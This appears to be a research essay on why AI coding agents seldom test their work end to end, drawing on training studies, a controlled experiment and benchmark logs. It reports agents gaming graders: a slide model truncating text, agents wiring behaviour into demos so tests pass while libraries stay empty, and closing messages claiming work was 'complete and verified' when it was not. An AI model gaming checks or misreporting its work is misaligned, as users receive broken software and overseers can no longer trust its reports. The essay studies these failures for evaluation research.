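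The trained model also improved in ways its reward didn't directly measure. For pages built from a written description, the grader judged functions from a screenshot without pressing any buttons, and this judgement made up only about 7% of the reward. The interaction score still rose from 79.8 to 90.8 in a separate evaluation where an agent operated the applications. A reward mostly for appearance can therefore lead to pages that work better, perhaps because both depend on the same coding skills.

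A model can also learn to exploit a grader that checks the finished page. The GLM-5 team trained a model to make presentation slides and rewarded it partly based on measurements of the slides as displayed on screen. The model learned to cut off text that was too long and manipulate the spacing, which produced good measurements even when the slides looked bad. The team had to fix the software that displayed and measured the slides to close these loopholes.

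None of these studies compared grading the code with grading the program in use while keeping everything else the same. Lu and colleagues compared rewards based on the screenshot alone, the agent's visit alone and both, with accuracies of 40.2%, 40.4% and 45.4%, but all three rewards came from the interface. *SWE-RL*, *Nemotron-Cascade* and *Satori-SWE* made comparisons only at the code level. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same tools and length penalty, grading one with hidden unit tests and the other by using the finished program. Researchers would then give both copies new tasks and count how often each opened the program without being told to. Until someone does this, the claim that test-based grading discourages user-level checks is supported only by the logic of the training rule and by indirect evidence.

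### Rewarding the appearance of success

A rival account holds that training not only fails to reward useful checks but also teaches agents to look successful. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a broad tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks it comes mainly from poor grading of tasks whose results are hard to check, and he suspects it is a collection of learned habits more than a deliberate plan.

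Greenblatt reports, mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that the models are very reluctant to test their work end to end and tend to write narrow unit tests they can be confident will pass. Even when he explicitly asked for end-to-end testing, they did it surprisingly badly. He is less confident in this observation than in his others, and he often gives models unusually hard tasks and leaves them unsupervised for long periods. He guesses that failing tests were correlated with low rewards in training, so the models learned to avoid seeing failures while still appearing to test well. He also says they may just have poor judgement about hands-on testing.

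The guess only works if testing itself lowers the grade in some way. Suppose 30% of attempts contain a fault. An agent that tests will see failures in many of them and get low grades, but an agent that doesn't test will get low grades for the same faults. The training rule compares the average reward with and without testing over many attempts, so finding faults isn't enough to make testing look harmful. But a false alarm could lead the agent to damage working code or run out of time, for example. Or the grader could read the agent's account of its work and lower the grade for a fault it would have missed if the agent hadn't reported it.

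That second possibility arises only if a confident closing message can sway the grader. Dou and colleagues avoided it by having their grader look only at the application, so the agent's increased talk of checking couldn't have directly raised its reward. What an agent says about checking can evidently come to differ from what it does even when training doesn't reward appearances, so such a difference is weak evidence for Greenblatt's account.

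Both accounts predict an agent that runs its unit tests and stops, but they differ on what would change this behavior. If training merely failed to reward browser checks, the agent should run more of them when asked directly or given a browser tool that is easier to use. It should also be as willing to test a page it suspects is broken as one it trusts. If training instead taught it to seek apparent success, the agent should prefer checks it expects to pass, even when other checks are easy to run. If asked to test the coupon field, it might take a screenshot of the field without pressing "Apply" and then report that it had tested the page. The poor end-to-end tests that Greenblatt saw fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler first account, because an agent that was never rewarded for testing pages may never have learned to do it well.

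The remedy also depends on which account is right. If agents skip checks because training doesn't reward them, grading the finished program should help, provided the agent has to find the faults itself. If training rewards apparent success, the new grader must also be hard to fool. A script that enters SAVE10 and requires a total of £45 would be difficult to fool, but a vision model that grades a screenshot might reward an attractive page with a broken button.

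The LessWrong essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes between habits reinforced by reward in training and behaviour that adapts to whatever will be rewarded. Its author thinks Greenblatt's examples look like habits, because they persist even after the user has made clear that they are unwelcome, whereas an agent trying to please whoever judges it should adapt. A commenter objects that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The author accepts that they can, but doubts that this explains their everyday behaviour. Greenblatt's own description is close to this view, since it involves many separate drives.

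The distinction affects how much a user's instructions can change an agent's checking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns of AIs that try to perform well only in ways that someone can check. If a coding agent works like that, telling it that the shop owner will try the coupon before paying should lead it to try the coupon in a browser itself. If it has a fixed habit, like the small model in Ding and colleagues' experiment that always looked up the file format first, the warning should make little difference. Greenblatt expects progress either way. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the problems he describes would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear, though he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

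## A controlled experiment with and without supplied tests

Giving an agent the same task with and without ready-made tests can show which checks it chooses for itself. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *Building to the Test*, published in June 2026. They ran GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works in a terminal, with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5. With each model, the agent did one task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. The researchers graded every run with the same 222 tests, which operate the finished work in a browser.

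### The task and the three conditions

The agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components, as a reusable Angular library. The original is about 5,800 lines of React code. React and Angular are rival toolkits for building web pages. Users can sort the table by clicking a column header, select rows, widen columns by dragging, move around with the arrow keys and scroll through 1,500 rows.

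The React code served as the specification and the agents could read all of it, so a vague request can't explain a poor result here. The task description asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos". It required the new table to match the original's behaviour and its appearance in the browser, and mentioned that automated checks would cover part of this. So even the agents that had no tests knew that the browser mattered and that the result would be tested. Expecting those checks may have made them less inclined to test it themselves.

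The task description was the same in all 18 runs. A second file of instructions differed between the conditions, which the paper labels c0, c3 and c9:

| Condition | Tests the agent can run | Instructions on checking | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests (c0) | None | Build and test the components to verify that they behave like the React version | When the agent believes the work is complete and correct |
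| Tests as an aid (c3) | All 222 | The same, plus a note that the tests can help but are not the goal | The same |
| Tests as the check (c9) | All 222 | Verify with the tests, fix what fails and run them again | When the tests pass and the agent has covered what the task requires |

Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name, such as "checkbox appears on row hover", and whether it passed, but they could not read its code. The tests operate web pages and cannot operate a library directly, so the agents first had to build demo pages that display the table. They were expected to use Storybook, a common tool for showing interface components on small demo pages called stories. Agents in both conditions with tests also received a copy of the React version's stories.

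The agents given tests as an aid also get example pages and a reason to build a demo, which the agents without tests don't have. Several instructions change together when the tests go from being an aid to being the check, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Differences between the conditions therefore can't be traced to any single sentence in the instructions.

### Without the tests

| Agent | First run | Second run | Third run |
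|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177 | 165 | 189 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148 | 166 | 173 |

Without the tests, the agents' libraries passed between 67% and 85% of the 222 tests. Each agent wrote between 1 and 11 files of unit tests, and none tried its library in a browser as a user would. In five of the six runs, the agent never considered doing so.

Claude's third run was the exception. The agent noted that it could run a fuller end-to-end test in a headless browser, which has no visible window, but decided against it because "the HTML renders correctly and the unit tests cover the logic". Besides running unit tests, it had apparently looked at the HTML from a running server, the text from which a browser builds a page. But a column header can appear correctly in the HTML and still do nothing when someone clicks it. The run scored 189, the best of the six, and Ma and colleagues describe the 33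 behaviours it missed as the interactive kind that unit tests can't reach.

Claude ended its second run with a small demo application and a closing message in which it called the work "complete and verified". That run scored the lowest of Claude's three.

These scores depend partly on code that the researchers wrote. The six runs produced no set of demo pages that the tests could operate, so the researchers built a set for each library after the run, each taking 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code. Such pages can add behaviour that the library lacks. In one GPT run, the pages originally supplied some keyboard navigation, and removing it lowered the score from 170 to 148. Ma and colleagues estimate the remaining error at one to eight behaviours per run, which is too small to explain the gap between these runs and the ones with tests.

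### With the tests

Eleven of the 12 runs with tests scored 221 or 222. Claude ran the tests between 35 and 114 times in each of its six runs. A complete pass took 52 seconds in the one run whose output the paper prints. None of the 12 runs delivered unit tests of its own.

Claude also worked much longer with the tests, spending 65 to 221 minutes on the task compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them. The agent decided when to finish in every condition, so a shortage of time didn't force the early stops. If effort kept Claude out of the browser, it was more likely the effort of setting up a check and deciding what it should look for than the time involved, because Claude was willing to spend hours on failures once a command listed them.

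However, the tests scored the agents' demo pages, and a demo page doesn't have to use the library. Suppose the shop owner from the coupon example wants to sell a discount service to other shops and asks for a sample checkout to demonstrate it, and the agent writes the discount calculation directly into that checkout. A browser test that enters SAVE10 and checks for £45 will pass, even if the service that other shops install can't calculate discounts. Several agents did the equivalent with the table, and Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test".

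### Tracing the behaviour to the library or the demo

To find out how often this happened, the researchers examined the code for four functions in each of the 12 runs, which produced 48 verdicts. The functions were selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid by keyboard. For each function, they looked for the library code that tracks its state, such as which rows the user has selected, and counted the places where the demo calls that code.

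| Verdict | The library's code for the function | What the demo runs | What a programmer who installs the library gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ND | Present | The library's code | Code that the browser tests have exercised |
| L2 | Present | Its own separate version | Code that the browser tests have never run |
| L1 | Missing, or only draws the controls | Its own version | No working function without further programming |

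GPT's first run with tests as the check produced an L2, because the library contained a service for resizing columns, but the demo never imported it and calculated the widths itself. GPT's second run in the same condition received four L1 verdicts because it delivered a single application file of 1,758 lines and no library. Claude's third run in that condition produced a subtler L1. Its library drew the handle for resizing a column and reported how far the user had dragged it, but only the demo calculated the new width.

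Twelve of the 48 verdicts were L2, and at least eight were L1. These verdicts came from at least seven of the 12 runs, including all five in which GPT used the tests. Claude's clear cases came from two runs in which the instructions made the tests the check. Claude's second run with tests as an aid passed all 222 tests with a demo that used the library for all four functions, so the set-up didn't force agents to bypass their libraries. The verdicts may understate the problem, because the audit counted almost any appearance of a library name in the demo's running code as real use.

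The researchers confirmed the verdicts with an ablation, an experiment that disables one part of a system to see what depends on it. They replaced the library's method for a function with one that does nothing, changed nothing else, and reran the relevant tests. If the demo relied on the library, some tests should fail.

| Run | Function | Verdict | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
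| GPT, tests as the check, first run | Resizing | L2 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude, tests as the check, first run | Resizing | ND | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Claude, tests as an aid, first run | Grid navigation | ND | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| GPT, tests as an aid, second run | Grid navigation | ND | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

Disabling GPT's resizing code didn't change the test results, while disabling Claude's made 12 of the 29 resizing tests fail. The other 17 presumably check things that don't depend on changing a width. The researchers repeated the experiment for all 12 L2 verdicts, and the number of passing tests stayed the same each time.

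This is strong evidence about which code was running, but not about whether the unused code works. The audit counts a function as present if the library has a method that manages its state, even if that method is faulty. The researchers could have attached the L2 libraries to their own demo pages, as they did for the runs without tests, but they scored these runs only on the agents' demos. So installing an L2 library could do a programmer no harm or a great deal. For an L1 the loss is clear, because the programmer didn't get a function they asked for.

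### The run that never ran the tests

GPT's third run with tests as an aid was the one that scored below 221. The agent finished in about nine minutes and 22 turns without running the supplied tests, building a demo or leaving any unit tests. It did deliver a library that handled all four functions, which the researchers scored through a thin demo of their own. The library passed 161 tests, well within the range of the runs without supplied tests.

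Ma and colleagues write only that the outcome coincided with staying out of the cycle of running tests and fixing failures, not that ignoring the tests protected the library. The run received ND for all four functions only because the agent built no demo that could have bypassed the library. Still, someone who needs a library might prefer this run's library to a demo that passes 222 tests with no library behind it.

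### Validation self-awareness

Ma and colleagues explain both results by the agents' lack of "validation self-awareness", which means choosing a check that suits the product and starting it without being asked. For a table library, this would mean building a small page that imports the library and then using the page. They found no validation self-awareness in the 18 runs. Without supplied tests, the agents relied on unit tests. With supplied tests, they left all the checking to those tests and wrote their code to pass them.

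The concept differs from self-criticism, which researchers usually measure by asking a model to review its own output. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure it either, because they supply the checks and so can't show whether the agent would have thought of them. Ma and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a product's behaviour an agent's own checks cover, and using that as a training target. They also raise training on test results as a possible cause, but their experiment can't test this.

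They argue that the agents can check their work but aren't disposed to, since an agent that runs tests 114 times is able to validate what it builds. The test runs are weak evidence of that ability, because running a supplied command and reacting to its output is much easier than deciding what to try in a browser and recognising a wrong result. Hong and colleagues' bug-finding experiment is better evidence, because Claude Opus 4.7 did such checks when asked, though far from perfectly.

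The figure of none in 18 also overstates the evidence, most of which comes from the six runs without tests. Agents in the other conditions were told about a browser check, and half of them were told to verify their work with it, so they had little reason to start one unprompted. Where their demos used the library, the supplied tests already exercised it much as a user would. Six runs is a small sample, and an agent that opened a browser in 39% of runs without tests would still go six in a row without opening one about 5% of the time, assuming the runs are independent.

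Ma and colleagues defend the small sample by saying that they want to show that a mechanism exists, not how common it is. This defence works well for the unused libraries, since one clear case proves that a near-perfect score can come with a missing library. It is less convincing as support for a claim about how agents generally behave, because the study covers only one product. It also compares two agents as GitHub ships them, so a difference between Claude and GPT could come from the model or from Copilot's handling of it. They leave other agents and other kinds of software to future work.

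Another, more modest possibility is that the agents simply performed the most obvious check their instructions suggested and stopped when it passed. When no tests were supplied, the instructions included the phrase "build and test your components", which in a software project usually means compiling the code and running unit tests. When tests were supplied, the instructions included a test command, and nearly every agent used it. Stopping there would still be a weakness, because a good engineer would notice that the check doesn't show whether the result works for a user, but adding a sentence to the instructions might help.

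### Integrity or competence

When an agent writes the table's behaviour into the demo and leaves the library unused, Ma and colleagues see a lack of integrity if it knows that the tests only stand in for the real goal and exploits this, or a lack of competence if it doesn't notice. Ignorance of normal practice is a weak excuse, since demo pages that import the library are standard in this kind of work. Fluent UI's own stories are built that way, and the agents with tests had a copy of them.

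Some of the agents' remarks suggest a failure of integrity, but they are ambiguous, because an agent that plans around the tests may leave out untested features without bypassing the library. In its third run with tests as the check, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and it then delivered no library code to manage selection, sorting or resizing. In its second run with tests as an aid, Claude set out to learn from the tests "the minimum implementation needed", but its library ended up doing all the work.

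Ma and colleagues cite the closing messages as evidence of a failure of competence. In its third run with tests as the check, GPT reported that it had implemented the "component library", though for those three functions the library only drew the controls. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent didn't notice that its description didn't match its code. But an agent that noticed the mismatch and wanted to look successful would write the same message, so the message fits Ryan Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking just as well.

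The recordings can't settle the question, because the companies encrypt the models' full reasoning and the researchers had only summaries, messages and actions. Asking the agent directly before the handover might reveal more. If it correctly answered that the demo's sorting code was not in the library, that would show it could see the difference when prompted, but not whether it had noticed while working.

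### Whether a browser was ready to use

The six runs without tests are evidence of a disposition against browser checks only if the agent already had a browser among its tools. If it had to install one first, the effort of setting it up could also explain why it didn't use one.

It's unclear from the paper's appendices which of these was the case. Every run began with the two instruction files, a short settings file and a script for downloading the React code, none of which supplies a browser. In the conditions with tests, the test command ran in Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on. The appendices don't state whether Chromium was also installed where the agents worked without tests, but even if it was, the instructions didn't mention it.

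GitHub's documentation is also unclear about whether Playwright is built into Copilot CLI. All the runs used version 1.0.56, listed under 29 May 2026 in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.56* (2026). An April 2026 copy of GitHub's reference page, *Command-line commands*, lists Playwright among the built-in tools that need no additional set-up, but its description of the option that turns off all built-in tools names only the connection to GitHub's own services. The copy online in July still listed Playwright as built in. However, a GitHub set-up guide names only the GitHub connection as built in and uses Playwright as an example of a tool that users add themselves.

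In *Copilot CLI docs appear inconsistent* (March 2026), the user aosama reported testing the claim by removing a manually added copy of Playwright from version 1.0.5 and asking the agent to open a page with its built-in browser tools. The agent replied, "Browser automation is unavailable." This was one prompt on one computer with an earlier version, so it doesn't establish what version 1.0.56 could do. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that the agents in the experiment had a browser tool and ignored it.

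The agents could probably have obtained a browser. They had a terminal, and their instructions had them download the React code from the internet, so installing Playwright should have taken only a few commands unless the set-up blocked it. In its third run without tests, Claude treated a headless browser as an available option but declined to use one, saying its existing checks were good enough. This suggests that judgement mattered more than missing tools, at least in that run. GPT's run that ignored the supplied tests is weaker evidence for this, because a browser check was certainly available but the agent would first have had to build the demo pages.

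A further experiment could give agents a working browser and no tests. Ma and colleagues propose several intermediate conditions, such as telling the agent only how many tests pass or giving it a verdict only at the end, but these vary what agents learn from the tests, not which tools they have. GitHub's cloud agent, a separate product that works on a remote computer, would suit this experiment. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025), it has been able to use a browser through Playwright since July 2025 to reproduce bugs and "validate its work". By default, GitHub limits that browser to pages hosted in the agent's own environment, which is enough for trying out a table. If agents with such a browser still stopped at unit tests, a lack of tools could not be the reason. If they opened the page and used the table, the effort of setting up a browser would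 explain much of what Ma and colleagues attribute to a missing disposition.

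## What the logs of agent runs show about checking

The data-table experiment covered 18 runs and one product. Researchers have also collected logs from many thousands of benchmark runs, in which agents work on hundreds of different tasks and mostly decide for themselves how to check the result. Few of these studies changed the agents' tools or instructions to test the effect, so they are weaker evidence about causes, but they give a much better idea of how often agents check their work and how reliable a passed check is.

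### Grading the work before the agent checks it

A benchmark normally grades only the final result. If an agent checks its work, changes something and then gets full marks, we can't tell from the grade whether the check found a real fault or the work was already right. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) solved this by also grading the work as it stood before the check. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1 and obtained 2,669 trajectories. Agents do these tasks in a terminal, and the examples listed by Harbor, a framework for running such benchmarks, are assembling proteins, debugging code and fixing security holes.

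For each run, three language models read the log and found the first complete candidate, the earliest version the agent could have handed in. A finished program that gives wrong answers counts, but a plan or a half-written file doesn't. The researchers then started a fresh copy of the task's environment, repeated the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official grader. This gave a valid grade in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts. Without seeing any grades, the three models also recorded whether the agent went on to check the candidate and what its first round of checks showed.

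In one run, the agent had to complete a proof in Coq, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It wrote a full proof, which became the candidate, and the official grader failed it. The agent then ran the Coq compiler, which reported an error in line 13. It rewrote that step, compiled the file again without errors and stopped. Luo and colleagues count this run as a wrong candidate, a caught error and a successful repair.

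### What a passed check is worth

The study's measures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given that another is true:

| Question | Probability | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent check its work? | P(check, given a complete candidate) | 99.53% |
| Does the check give a usable result? | P(usable result, given a check) | 99.36% |
| Does the check catch wrong work? | P(error shown, given a wrong candidate) | 61.43% |
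| Is the work really wrong when the check shows an error? | P(wrong candidate, given an error shown) | 92.65% |
| Does correct work pass? | P(pass, given a correct candidate) | 90.25% |
| Is work that passes correct? | P(correct candidate, given a pass) | 51.52% |
| Does the agent repair an error it caught? | P(correct final result, given a wrong candidate and an error shown) | 49.36% |

The agents almost always checked their work, and the errors they found were nearly always real. But only about half of the candidates that passed were correct. Although 90% of correct candidates passed, the share was this low because only 31.93% of all candidates were correct on average.

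Take 1,000 candidates, of which 320 are correct and 680 are wrong. About 90% of the correct ones pass, which makes 288. The checks catch about 61% of the wrong ones, and the other 39%, or 265, pass as well. So there are 553 passes, and 288 of them are correct. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form gives

P(correct, given a pass) = (0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) ≈ 0.52

The calculation is approximate because it divides figures already averaged across models, which is not the same as averaging each model's ratio. It also counts wrong candidates as passing if their checks gave no usable result, though there were few of these. The result is still close to the published 51.52%.

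A pass raised the chance that the work was correct from about 32% to 52%, because correct candidates passed about 2.3 times as often as wrong ones. In the coupon example, the unit tests pass whether the field name is right or wrong, so a pass doesn't change the chance that the name is right. For a pass to mean a 90% chance of correct work, with the other numbers unchanged, the checks would have to catch about 95% of wrong candidates.

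How much a pass means also depends on who did the work:

| Model | Correct before checking | Wrong candidates caught | Correct, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.02% | 69.75% | 29.75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.24% | 49.60% | 64.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.24% | 57.79% | 67.32% |

Of these three models, the small Qwen3.5-9B caught the largest share of its own errors, but its passing verdicts were the least reliable because so much of its work was wrong. The stronger models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to find. A user has more reason to believe "all checks passed" from a strong model, but mainly because the model is better at the task, not at checking.

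The 61% figure is generous in two ways. The labelling rules count an error as shown if the output plainly contradicts a requirement, even when the agent doesn't notice. And because the candidate is the earliest complete version, one that fails to compile counts as a wrong candidate that the agent caught, though most programmers would see fixing it as part of writing the program. The rate is probably lower for faults that remain after the program compiles, which are the ones that reach users. However, the figure covers only the first round of checks, and an agent may find more faults later.

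### From finding an error to repairing it

Agents repaired about half of the errors they caught, ranging from 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75.68% for GLM-5.2. In the example of 1,000 candidates, the checks would catch about 418 of the 680 wrong ones, and the agent would repair about 206 of those 418.

Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points from the first candidate to the final result, and by at least 14.6 points for every model. Luo and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that couldn't check, so some of that gain may come from work the agents would have done anyway. They also report a correlation of 0.98 between a model's repair rate and its final accuracy. But there are only ten models, and some correlation is inevitable because every successful repair adds to final accuracy. They then trained smaller models on a stronger model's checks and repairs.

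Errors may be hard to repair partly because signs of them appear late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models from 2025. A language model drafted the labels, but two people read every run and decided the final labels. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half had passed the point of no recovery by around step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of failure by around step 16. "No recovery" means that the agent didn't recover, not that it couldn't have. An agent that looks at its work only when it thinks it has finished may already have built a lot on top of the mistake.

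An error that gets past the first checks is likely to stay in the code. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 features to build in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but nobody told the agents the results. The agents passed 62.7% of the first stages, but only 28.5% of the features worked as a whole at the end. Even the best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

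That detection rate is far lower than 61%, but these errors had already escaped the agent's checks once, and the agent was now working on a new request. Its own tests rarely went back to earlier stages. Suppose the shop owner accepts the coupon field without trying it and then asks for gift cards. The agent will test the gift cards, but the coupon will stay broken unless the agent also happens to apply SAVE10.

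### The tests that agents write for themselves

The Terminal-Bench studies count many kinds of check together. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* looks at one kind, the test files that agents write while they work. It uses 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. All of the agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a command line and little else. In 3,000 of the runs, six models from 2025 worked with the standard prompt:

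| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but solved nearly as many issues as the best model. It may have checked its work in other ways, because the count includes only new files with names that mark them as tests. Short checks typed into the command line and runs of the project's existing tests are not counted.

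Many of the test files did little strict testing. In the files of the other five models, the researchers counted 8,796 assertions, which compare a result with some condition and fail if it doesn't hold, and 44,196 statements that print a value, or about five prints for every assertion. A print statement doesn't check whether the value is right, so the model has to read the output and decide. Between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions, depending on the model, required an exact value. Those checks are strict, but the model that wrote the code also chose the expected value.

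Agents also ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to solve (6.45 times on average) than on issues they solved (4.82 times). Difficult issues probably lead to both more testing and more failures, so the logs alone can't show whether the tests help or do harm.

The other 2,000 runs are more informative because the researchers changed the prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any, then compared each with its earlier runs on the same issues:

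| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent changed as asked | Issues solved, before and after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 93.2% | 359 and 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 36.8% | 371 and 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 and 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 and 291 | −32.9% |

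None of the differences in the number of issues solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had solved. Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens when told not to write tests, without a statistically significant change in the number of issues it solved.

These results don't rule out a benefit from writing tests. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so its tests may have been moderately useful. The agents that wrote no new tests could still run the project's own, and some of the old and new runs used different versions of the harness. Success was also defined as passing the project's tests, so the experiment can't show what a check through a user interface would have added.

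The experiment shows that a few sentences in the prompt can change how often an agent writes tests. With them, GPT-5.2 went from writing almost no test files to writing at least one on nearly every task. It was already able to write tests but rarely did. Gemini 3 Pro changed on fewer tasks, but it had less room to change because it was already writing tests on 62% of tasks.

Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *EGSS*, a paper on choosing between several attempted repairs. Their agent, using Kimi-K2-Instruct, wrote and ran its own tests in 440 of 500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, and 157 of those 440 runs still failed. They call this "self-deceptive debugging", but the numbers don't show whether the agent's last test had passed or whether the agent believed its repair was right.

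Mao and colleagues give the model's overall success rate as 63.2%, or 316 of 500. If that figure comes from the same runs, the agent solved 283 of the 440 issues on which it tested its work (64%) and 33 of the 60 on which it didn't (55%). With only 60 runs in the smaller group, the gap could easily be due to chance. The agent also had standing instructions to "verify results", so the 440 runs are weak evidence of what it would have done unprompted.

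### Mocks in the tests that agents leave behind

Most of the test files in these benchmark runs are temporary, but other developers will rely on the tests that agents commit to real projects. Hora and Robbes found that agents' test commits add mocks more often than other developers' do. They also found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other developers' commits, so agents don't neglect tests in general.

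To find mocks, the researchers searched the test code for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and counted a commit if it introduced at least one new such name. They inspected 100 of these commits by hand, and 94 contained mocks. However, a large commit is more likely than a small one to contain at least one mock, so part of the gap between 36% and 26% could come from size if agents make larger test commits. Differences between projects explain at most some of the gap, because in repositories where agents were especially active, the figures were 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else.

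The kind of stand-in also affects which faults a test can catch. Agents mostly used mocks in the narrow sense, which check that the code under test calls a component in the expected way. Other developers also often used fakes, which are simplified but working versions of a component. A fake shop server that read the `coupon` field would have exposed the coupon fault, but a mock that returns £45 whatever it receives would not. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically, which would fit the explanation based on effort.

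### Why agents that always check may never open a browser

In the data-table experiment, none of the six agents without supplied tests tried its library in a browser. In the terminal study, agents checked their work 99.53% of the time. Both results can be true because the terminal study counts almost any command that produces evidence about the finished work as a check. Running a test, compiling the program, sending a request to a server, and listing a folder to see whether a file exists all count. A statement that the work "looks correct" doesn't. By this standard, an agent that runs its unit tests and stops has verified its work. The agent with the broken coupon field would count as having checked a wrong candidate and missed the error.

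The terminal tasks also give agents little reason to use a browser, since many have no web page to open. The user of a Coq proof wants it to compile, so running the compiler in the terminal is an end-to-end check. The agents also had only one tool. Harbor's *Terminus-2* describes the study's harness as built around a single interactive terminal session. An agent could install a browser from there and control it with a script, but we can't tell from these logs what it would do if a browser were already available and it had a web page to test. Benchmarks built around web applications are better suited to that question.

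The harness may encourage checking in other ways. Under the rules for labelling the logs, the three models must ignore "confirmation prompts", which suggests that the harness may ask the agent to confirm that it has finished. Such a question could lead the agent to take another look. Luo and colleagues argue that the harness doesn't encourage checking, because its standard instructions never include verifying a finished solution. That is a good reason to think that models check of their own accord, but the researchers used only one harness for this part of the study, so they couldn't measure the harness's effect.

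The labels contain errors. On 20 runs with labels that people had reviewed and corrected, the three models were right between 77% and 87% of the time. That test covered whether a candidate existed, whether a check followed and what the check found. It didn't cover exactly when the candidate was complete, which all three models agreed on in 74% of runs. A majority vote removes some mistakes, and errors of this size are unlikely to make rare checking look nearly universal, but they could move the 61% and the 52% by several points.

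Ryan Greenblatt's guess is that training taught models to avoid seeing failures. The agents in the terminal study don't seem to do this wherever they can, since they ran checks that exposed errors in most of their wrong candidates. The guess could still hold for checks that take more effort or are easier to skip, such as trying out a web page.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) has the opposite problem of defining checking too narrowly. It analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models, using a program that sorts each action into one of ten categories, none of which is for using the software's interface. A run counts as verified only if a test from a recognised test framework passes after the last change to the code. A run would therefore count as verified if the agent reran its mocked unit tests and they passed, but not if it only opened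 the shop, applied SAVE10 and read a total of £45.

Their data are more useful for showing what agents do with extra effort. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Code's reasoning setting from the lowest to the highest level they tested with Claude Opus 4.8, the average run grew from 31.3 actions to 54.4. More than half of the additional actions went into exploring and reading the project. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its own changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. This review checks the source code, the level furthest from the user. The tasks were repairs to existing code, and many probably had no page to try, so rereading the changes may have been sensible. But the result is no reason to expect an agent with more time to move on from the code to the interface.

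Among these studies, the *FeatureArc* labels come closest to recording the level of a check. Wang and colleagues label the strongest check an agent ran at the end of a stage as a relevant test, an unrelated test, a manual check of behaviour, a build or nothing. They also label whether the agent's checks covered all of the stated requirements, some of them, or only details of the code. But all manual checks of behaviour are in one category, so calling the discount function from the command line and pressing "Apply" on the checkout page would get the same label, even though the logs contain the commands needed to distinguish them.

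## Benchmarks that grade the working application

Several recent benchmarks give an agent both a web page to test and a browser to test it in, a situation that terminal logs don't cover. The agent builds a web application, and a second program then opens the application and tries to use it. Some of these benchmarks also record how the agent worked, including how often it opened a browser. Comparing their scores with those from benchmarks that only run tests gives some idea of how well passing code-level tests predicts whether the software works for a user.

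### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, March 2026) tested 16 models on building web applications from scratch. The evaluation company Vals AI runs the benchmark. Half of its 100 specifications are public, and the reported scores come from the other half, which is held back. Each specification is a short description, in the words of someone who doesn't program, of an application such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation site or an internal tool for approving purchases. The agent works for up to five hours in OpenHands, an open-source harness that gives it a terminal, a browser, a database, and test versions of an email service and a payment service.

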